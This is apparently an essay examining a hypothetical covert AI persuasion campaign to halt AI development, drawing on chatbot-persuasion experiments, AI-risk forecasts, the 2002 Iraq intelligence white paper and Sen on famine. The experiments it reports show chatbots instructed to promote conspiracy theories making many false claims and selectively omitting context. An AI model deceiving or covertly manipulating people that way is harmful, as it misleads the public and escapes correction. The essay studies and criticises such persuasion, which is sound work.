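In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without safeguards, the rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size. The newer models were all good at both tasks, though which they did better varied by model. On average, the chatbots that were free to lie came close to being symmetric weapons in Alexander's sense.

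However, large changes of mind were more common toward disbelief in the first experiment. Of those who heard the case against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points in that direction, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward belief. The researchers noticed this only in the data afterwards, so it needs a proper test.

The instruction to use only accurate claims made a much bigger difference. It cut the upward effect by about two-thirds and left the downward effect roughly intact. GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only about 64% as effective as without the accuracy instruction.

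The AI still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, mostly with accurate claims. It picked suggestive facts and left out the context, much as the tobacco companies did with their research. Critics of an open campaign can point this out and hold the campaign to a promise of accuracy. In a covert campaign, no outsider can tell whether the persuader instructed the AI to be accurate, or dropped that instruction when the results were disappointing.

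The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories when told to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points. A model that won't mislead people is a useful safeguard, but the plan to persuade the world calls for an AI that does what its operators ask, and they could choose a more compliant one. When Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theories, between 41% and 89% of their claims were false.

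Listeners don't make up for this by spotting the lies. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their AI partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, far more than anyone could look up in a quarter of an hour.

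Long experience with an adviser helps people judge it only if they learn how the advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 reasoning questions with definite answers, then had them discuss five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

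When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see it, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. True claims had an advantage only among people who were very confident in their answers. Nobody can show the public the correct answer about the danger from AI after each conversation, so a persuader who was wrong could stay persuasive for a long time.

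Debunking a theory affected people's willingness to post about it more than promoting it did. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the theories, they raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the proportion willing to post in support rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of those rises was statistically significant.

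The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the prospect of public criticism discourages people from spreading false claims, but it would also help to hide a covert persuader's mistakes. Thousands of people could come to believe something false through private chats and rarely mention it where anyone might challenge it.

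### What it takes to undo a false belief

Costello and colleagues ended the experiments with a correction so that participants wouldn't leave believing falsehoods. Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory first read that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, the first chatbot's hidden instructions, and orders to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. The first chatbot raised that to 99%, and the second lowered it to 10%.

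Salvi and colleagues also told people the truth afterwards, but without arguing about any book's merits. They explained the experiment's purpose, named the sponsored books, and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the proportion who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only 30–39% had initially kept it, so roughly one in seven of those people gave it up. This is weak evidence that mistakes persist, because the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books and many of these people may have been happy with their choice.

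Warning people in advance has had mixed results. When Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Like the notice that EU law has required from chatbot providers since August 2026, the label told users that they were talking to an AI, which at least 98% of every group already knew.

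A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to conceal its aim. This reduced the effect to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar result from two experiments that gave participants less information. In these experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that AI can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side selectively. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%, and telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect.

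Disclosure seems to be more useful before a conversation than after it. People who already know the persuader's motive can argue back during the conversation, and the people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported doing so more. People who learn the motive afterwards already have many arguments in mind, and knowing that the source was biased doesn't tell them which are false. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) makes the related point that disclosure can change how people see a message and its source without changing how they respond to the argument. A rebuttal gives people a reason to drop each false argument, and often a better explanation to replace it.

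A general warning may also make people discount good arguments along with bad ones. The rebuttals in the fourth conspiracy experiment were more selective. People whose chatbot had argued against a theory had a corrective conversation too, and it left them about as sceptical as before.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The correction for conspiracy theories included a written disclosure as well as a rebuttal, so nobody knows how much the rebuttal alone did. The correction also targeted factual beliefs, while the other disclosures concerned political opinions and taste in books. Orchinik and Rand warn that their results may not apply to factual beliefs.

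The same design shows why a covert campaign would be hard to correct. The second chatbot had a complete record of the first one's instructions and messages, and it reached the person within minutes. Opponents of a covert campaign would have no such record and would not know whom to contact. False claims about AI risk are also harder to correct than false claims about chemical trails, because there is no agreed figure for the risk to replace a wrong one.

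The experiments help explain why a persuader might hide anyway. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's instructions, people were less persuaded, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted harsher penalties for it. But about half of the persuasive effect remained. Those people had just read that the chatbot had been told to deceive them, so a campaign that was open from the start might keep more than half.

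Some mistakes would fade without any correction. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring if the persuader talks to each person only once, but a campaign could return every week. It could also get what it wanted before the effect wore off. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI have sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes, and the results of that behaviour, such as petition signatures and laws, can remain after people lose interest in the cause.

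None of these experiments tested a superhuman persuader that could bring about a worldwide halt. They used commercial chatbots from 2024 to 2026, mostly in single short conversations with paid volunteers. A much stronger AI might leave fewer signs for people to notice, and its arguments might be harder to rebut. The conspiracy experiments are mildly encouraging, because the second chatbot, which was always GPT-4o, reversed the persuasion even when a much newer model had done the persuading. Apparently a weaker model can undo a stronger model's persuasion if it can read everything the stronger model wrote.

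## When the estimate of the risk is wrong

Anyone who campaigns to halt AI development has to judge how likely a catastrophe is if development continues. Nobody can check that judgment against past cases, because AI has never caused such a catastrophe. People who have thought hard about the question give estimates from about one in a million to 95%.

### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and added that the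 company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also thought current risks were low, so his estimate is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

Other prominent people in AI have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Axios adds that people inside a lab may use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people hear it the way they would hear a warning about an aeroplane.

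Within a week of Hubinger's post, the software engineer Jake Gold objected to the number itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He points out that most people will take 10% from an "alignment science lead" for an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. He is right about the record, but it doesn't follow that the risk is small, since an estimate of 0.1% has the same problem.

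Larger groups give a better idea of how widely estimates vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

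| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | The same | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related work, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100 | Median 25%, middle half 14–50%, range 5–95% |
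| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ. The safety leaders' question is broader than the panel's because it includes futures where people permanently lose power but all stay alive. Hubinger's is narrower than the panel's, yet he gives a more than 10% chance that everyone dies by about 2036. The median panel expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050.

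The panel's written comments show one reason for the disagreement. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert thought such a disaster likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A large part of the dispute is therefore whether people will get a warning that they can survive and learn from, and nobody has any data on that.

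Months of argument don't settle the matter either. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats made forecasts in a tournament the institute ran. It rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. In the results, published in 2023, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Among everyone who gave a figure above zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

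This is a problem for anyone who hopes open debate will produce an agreed estimate of the risk, because these people were willing to debate and had reasons to listen. It is at least as big a problem for a persuader, because whichever side they take, informed people on the other side have already heard the arguments and weren't convinced.

### Which way the forecasts have missed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 short-range questions that had resolved, out of 172 in the tournament. The forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

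| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Later forecasts have had the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May the evaluation group METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. Experts had also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society since the previous summer,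 and superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano has changed his mind in the same direction. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it irreversibly in the very near term.

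The superforecasters were more sceptical about extinction than the experts and made larger errors on AI progress. The panel's own estimates of the danger are also five times higher for the rapid scenario than for the slow one. I think this should move a sceptic somewhat, but it doesn't show that the low estimates of catastrophe are wrong, because the errors in the tournament didn't all favour the people who expected more change. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

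More importantly, the institute found no relationship between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how much danger they saw by 2100. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were about as worried as the rest. So although forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, nobody knows whether they have overestimated or underestimated the risk of catastrophe.

In the tournament, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This is Condorcet's point again, though the improvement applied to questions that resolved within three years. A persuader can look up the published medians, but one who followed them wouldn't be acting on an estimate of 25%.

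Published estimates also get corrected. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, an outside reader noticed a mistake involving a question about AI progress. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, which isn't quite the same as asking for their own probability. Another critic published a full explanation, and the institute revised its report. If the same mistake had been in a private memo, probably nobody would have caught it.

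### Who starts a campaign

A secret campaign is likely to rest on an unusually high estimate of the risk, because people with lower estimates don't start one. This is true even if everyone is honest and competent.

Suppose that the true chance of catastrophe is 2%, and that 20 groups are each capable of running a covert campaign for a halt. Each group is as likely to guess too high as too low, and about two-thirds of them land within a factor of three of the truth, between 0.7% and 6%. Each will go ahead if its own estimate reaches 10%. (How high that threshold ought to be depends on what a mistaken campaign would cost.) If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, any one group has about a 7% chance of reaching the threshold. If the groups judge separately, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

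1 − (1 − 0.07)^20 ≈ 0.77

So a campaign probably happens even though the typical group estimates the risk correctly and would not run one. Half of the groups that go ahead would put the risk above 14%, seven times the true figure. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take an action alone, the person who takes it is usually the one who most overestimates its value.

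The numbers are invented, and the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the groups' errors are independent. Real groups read the same essays and know the same people, so their errors overlap. That makes a campaign less likely than 77% if their shared view is about right, and makes several campaigns likely if it is too high. The second assumption is that the true chance is 2%. If it is 20%, about three-quarters of the groups would reach the threshold, and the ones who acted would not be making a mistake. The calculation doesn't show that the risk is low, but it does mean that being convinced enough to act is weaker evidence of a high risk than it feels to the persuader.

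A group could correct for overestimating the risk if it knew how many others had looked at the same evidence and decided against a campaign. If nineteen had, it should doubt its own estimate. But groups that consider a secret campaign and drop the idea don't announce it, and the group that goes ahead can't ask others without revealing its plan. Secrecy also discourages the group from including skeptics. A colleague who thinks the risk is 1% is a poor recruit and might talk to a journalist, so the people left to check the estimate mostly share it.

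Open campaigners select themselves in the same way. Most of the 59 safety leaders had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to, which probably explains some of the gap between their median and the panel's. But when the campaigners are known, anyone can allow for this self-selection. Hubinger's readers could see where he worked and what he worked on. Some objected to his number, and some of his colleagues defended him.

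The same selection would apply to a campaign in the opposite direction. Suppose an executive at an AI company sincerely believes that the risk is negligible and that frightened voters are about to stop cures for diseases. The executive could use the same accounts and chatbots to calm people down, and those most confident that the fear was groundless would be the most likely to try. If the fear were justified, this would be the worse of the two mistakes, since people can survive an unnecessary halt. The conspiracy experiments give no reason to expect the technology to favour the side that is right.

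Both campaigns could also run at once. Each side would then have a reason to think the other's campaign justified its own secrecy, and the public's view of the danger would depend partly on which side had the better models.

### Whether an AI would estimate better

The persuader might let the AI estimate the risk. A system capable enough to persuade the world could presumably read every relevant paper, notice contradictions that people miss, and work through more scenarios than any panel. It also has no career in AI safety to protect. If it forecasts better than any human, the spread of human estimates may not matter much.

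It is hard to know whether the AI is better at this particular question. Operators can test an AI forecaster on events that resolve within months. But in the tournament, people's accuracy on such questions was unrelated to their views on long-term danger, so a good record didn't show whose long-term view to believe. An AI with an excellent record on elections and benchmarks could still be far off on extinction. This might not apply to an AI much better than any human, since the human forecasters were fairly similar in skill and only 38 questions had resolved, but nobody could confirm that before the campaign had to start.

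The AI might also repeat its operators' error, because it learned about AI risk from what people have written, including the essays that convinced the operators. The operators also choose the wording of the question and decide when to stop asking. Suppose they already believe the risk is high, and each new phrasing has a one-in-five chance of producing a high estimate. If they treat a low estimate as a sign of a badly worded question and try again, they have about an 89% chance of getting a high one within ten tries (1 − 0.8^10). They could do this in good faith. Asking the same model a thousand times doesn't help much, because all the answers share the model's errors.

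An AI's reasons would be more useful than its estimate of the risk. If it found an argument that settled the dispute between the superforecasters and the experts, both groups could check it, and a persuader with such an argument would have much less need to act covertly. The persuader might reply that the decisive evidence is too dangerous to publish, for instance because it explains how to build the dangerous system. Governments regularly say this about military intelligence, and in one case the secret evidence later became public.

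### The doubts missing from the case against Iraq

In October 2002, shortly before the US Congress voted on whether President George W. Bush could use force against Iraq, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was the public counterpart of a National Intelligence Estimate, the classified joint judgment of US intelligence agencies, and members of Congress could cite it in the debate. The case is a mild version of the problem that covert persuasion poses, because the government argued under its own name, everyone knew what it wanted, and it withheld only some of its doubts.

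Officials began the white paper in May 2002 after a request from the White House's National Security Council, and they had a draft by July, as Prados shows in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. Senators did not ask for the classified estimate until September. Staff wrote the estimate in about three weeks instead of the usual months, then used its main findings for the white paper. *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), by Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller of the Carnegie Endowment, compares the two texts, as does the Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004.

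| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some, and could use them "potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, though with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium, but the Department of Energy thinks they probably aren't | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium, but "some" disagree |
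| Drones | Probably for spreading germs, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for spreading germs |
| When Iraq would use such weapons | Low confidence in any answer | Nothing |

The names missing from the white paper mattered as much as the missing caveats. The Department of Energy employs the government's specialists in uranium enrichment, and the Air Force was mainly responsible for judging drones. A reader would have thought that a few unnamed people disagreed with the experts, without knowing that some of those people were experts themselves.

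It is less clear that anyone set out to mislead. Officials told the committee they removed "we judge" for stylistic reasons, because the paper might appear in the name of the whole government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. They also said they didn't publish disagreements between agencies in case Iraq learned which cover story would sound believable. Nobody could tell the committee who had added the words about the US homeland. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction", but Mathews and Miller found a few that made the public version less alarming, such as the removal of a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germs.

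Several groups could have tested the claims if they had known about the doubts. Engineers outside the government could have said whether the tubes would suit centrifuges or rockets. Journalists could have asked the Department of Energy why it disagreed. Members of Congress had access to the classified text, and some senators asked about its caveats in a closed session on 2 October, according to the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. But they couldn't discuss what they had read with outside specialists or voters.

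Outsiders could find an error quickly once they had the evidence. The classified estimate also included reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which the State Department's intelligence staff doubted. After the United States gave the UN's nuclear agency documents about a supposed deal with Niger, the agency announced on 7 March 2003 that they were forgeries. The CIA accepted this four days later, as Kerr (2004) recounts in *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*, but the invasion still began on 20 March.

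The rest came out too late to affect the decision. The White House released parts of the classified estimate in July 2003. The Senate committee's report followed a year later, 21 months after the white paper, and the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said the assessments had been wrong and largely unsupported by the available intelligence. The committee could show how the public text differed by comparing it with the classified estimate, which the CIA's director, George Tenet, had resisted writing. According to an article republished by Global Policy Forum, the distortions would have been much harder to detect without that estimate. Someone running a covert AI campaign would have no committee asking for the private version of their risk estimate.

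Jackson, in FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, doubts that publishing the full text would have changed many minds in Congress. Few members read it. Aides responsible for the document told the *Washington Post* that no more than six senators had gone beyond the five-page summary, but 22 senators later told another newspaper that they had read the whole document. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, read it and voted against the war. The Senate approved the use of force by 77 votes to 23, so at least 28 senators would have had to switch to defeat it.

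The full text was also wrong about the main point. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, though the department didn't think the tubes were part of it. The State Department's analysts, who were the most sceptical, still saw at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons technology. Someone who read every dissent would have been less certain, but would probably still have thought that Iraq was armed.

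More time might not have helped the analysts either. The committee concluded that the rush didn't cause the basic errors. Much of the text repeated what the agencies had already written, and most of the analysts who were asked said they would have reached the same main conclusions. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's report, does record a complaint from a Department of Energy analyst that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur" in the three weeks.

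So the October vote would probably have gone the same way. Publication could still have made a difference in the five months between the vote and the invasion. UN inspectors were back in Iraq from November, and reports of what they failed to find would have meant more to people who knew that the Department of Energy and the Air Force had doubted the claims from the start. That might not have stopped a president who already had permission to go to war.

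## When the risk is real but the policy is wrong

A persuader who has judged the danger correctly still has to choose a policy, and people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Counting only the interests of people alive now, he concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

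A risk estimate covers only what happens if development continues. To choose a policy, the persuader also has to know how likely catastrophe is under that policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 20% if governments do nothing. A halt that holds cuts it to 5%, but a halt that collapses raises it to 30%, because frightened and secretive developers then race each other. If the halt has a 60% chance of holding, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, so it is worth trying. If it has only a 30% chance of holding, the risk is 22.5%, which is worse than doing nothing. A persuader could therefore be right about the 20% and still make things worse by misjudging whether the halt would hold, for example by misreading Chinese politics.

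### The proposals on the table

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll doesn't show what a government should do about chips or inspections.

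Scher and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but allow work on things like drug discovery and self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who broke the rules.

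*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarizes Yudkowsky's proposal more bluntly. He would collect the chips in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He thinks partial measures achieve almost nothing. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and everyone would die slightly later. If North Korea built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have other states destroy it with conventional weapons, and he wants them to say so in advance so that nobody miscalculates.

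The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed it in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. A sentence quoted by Reece (2026) describes this as an "option to buy time". Someone can sign the letter without believing that a slowdown is necessary now. OpenAI supported the letter and predicted, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

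Amodei thinks the time has come for a slowdown, but not for a pause. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His November plan would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model, and to admit outside testers and resident evaluators. It would also let the government block dangerous models, and would bar a much stronger model from helping build its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

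Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and has postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident caused the delay.

People who share Amodei's alarm have criticized this plan as too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.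 Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

### How a halt could backfire

The most common objection to a halt is that less careful developers would carry on. Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses illustrative rather than measured numbers to model a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In the model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. Some rules that slowed only the leader made the leader's own AI less likely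 to cause a catastrophe but made a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely, because the follower drew level just when both countries had dangerous systems.

A treaty that binds both countries avoids this problem if they keep to it. Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, since it takes thousands of specialised chips. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice.

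Even a halt that everyone obeys could create new risks. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity isn't ready to build superintelligence, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he warns that chips could accumulate during a moratorium. Many developers might also end up just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. In Gan's model, chips accumulate while both countries comply, so a country that cheated could catch up faster and the other would have less time to respond. Each country then has to monitor the other more closely, and after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause in one prominent plan.

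Better training methods could also undo a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21, which is too little to need approval under their treaty. They therefore want to ban research into such methods too.

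The best reply is that a halt also gives safety researchers time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month sprint to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start cuts this to 15% if the lab moves its research chips to safety work. But a pause that starts after about month 16 or 17 increases the danger, because by then the lab already has a dangerous system and there is little development left for new safety knowledge to protect. The calculation also assumes that after the pause the lab develops no faster than it would have before and lets customers use the extra chips, but a company that had just lost a year might try to catch up.

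Someone could misuse the power needed to enforce a halt. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could interview researchers, track the jobs of people who had worked on restricted topics, and place auditors inside organisations. A council that starts with only the United States and China could amend the treaty and ignore other countries' suggestions. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of this could serve an authoritarian government, but they think the current path is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who runs their institute, argues in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that whoever controlled one would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and its builders could control it. If it is a century away,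 the public would gain very little from giving inspectors these powers.

People would also lose any benefits the stopped AI would have brought. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports a brief pause just before full deployment in many cases, but warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. One danger listed in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* is that a temporary pause becomes permanent and people never get the benefits.

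However, people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. One guest on a podcast summarised by Reed was fairly unworried about economic growth because society could spend years learning to use existing models. Learning to use them helps more with office work than with diseases that today's models can't cure.

### Who would notice

Outsiders matter most where they would see a failure before the people in charge do.

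| What goes wrong | Early sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful developers take over | Stronger foreign models, or engineers and chips that vanish from view | Anyone, if the developers publish; otherwise spies and whistleblowers |
| Chips and methods pile up | Rising chip sales, and small models that keep improving | Chip makers, independent engineers, hobbyists |
| Enforcers abuse their power | Inspectors interfere with harmless projects | The researchers involved, then journalists and courts |
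| People lose benefits | Regulators block particular projects | Scientists and patients, but nobody can point to a cure that was never found |

Outside critics can do little about a secret foreign laboratory, because intelligence agencies have most of the evidence. For the other failures, people who didn't choose the policy hold most of the early evidence, and some of them would have reasons to keep quiet. The draft treaty forbids states to allow the publication of prohibited research, so a scientist who found that a restriction was unnecessary might not be able to show why. Its whistleblower protections cover people who report violations or other activities that risk human extinction, but not an engineer who reports that the halt is doing pointless harm.

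A halt brought about by a covert campaign would still be a public law. Chip makers and patients could complain about it, so covert persuasion doesn't disable criticism of the policy as completely as it does criticism of the risk estimate. But it does prevent a proper comparison of the remedies beforehand. If an AI has privately convinced millions of people that only a total ban will save them, Lifland's conditional pause and Amodei's waiting period won't get a fair hearing. The campaign could also continue after the law passed and persuade the same people that anyone who complained was reckless or paid by the industry.

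### Sen on famine

The economist Amartya Sen's work on famine is the best-known evidence of what happens when complaints don't reach a government. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) and elsewhere, he argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. A government that has to win elections has a strong reason to prevent famine, and newspapers and opposition parties warn it early of problems.

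His main comparison is between India and China. India had famines almost until the end of British rule, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. Independent India had severe crop failures too, but its governments usually responded in time. During a 1973 drought in the state of Maharashtra, the authorities created about five million temporary jobs so that people could afford food. China generally did better than India at feeding its people and treating their illnesses, but between 1958 and 1961 it had probably the deadliest famine in history.

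The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China within a few years. Officials moved peasants into communes, sent many to make steel, and took grain for the cities and for export. Local leaders were competing for praise and afraid to report failure, so they claimed enormous harvests. Sen writes that at the height of the famine the authorities thought they had 100 million more tonnes of grain than they did. Newspapers couldn't print the truth and there was no opposition to demand it, so disastrous policies continued for about three years. Sen quotes Mao telling officials in 1962 that without democracy they couldn't know what was happening lower down.

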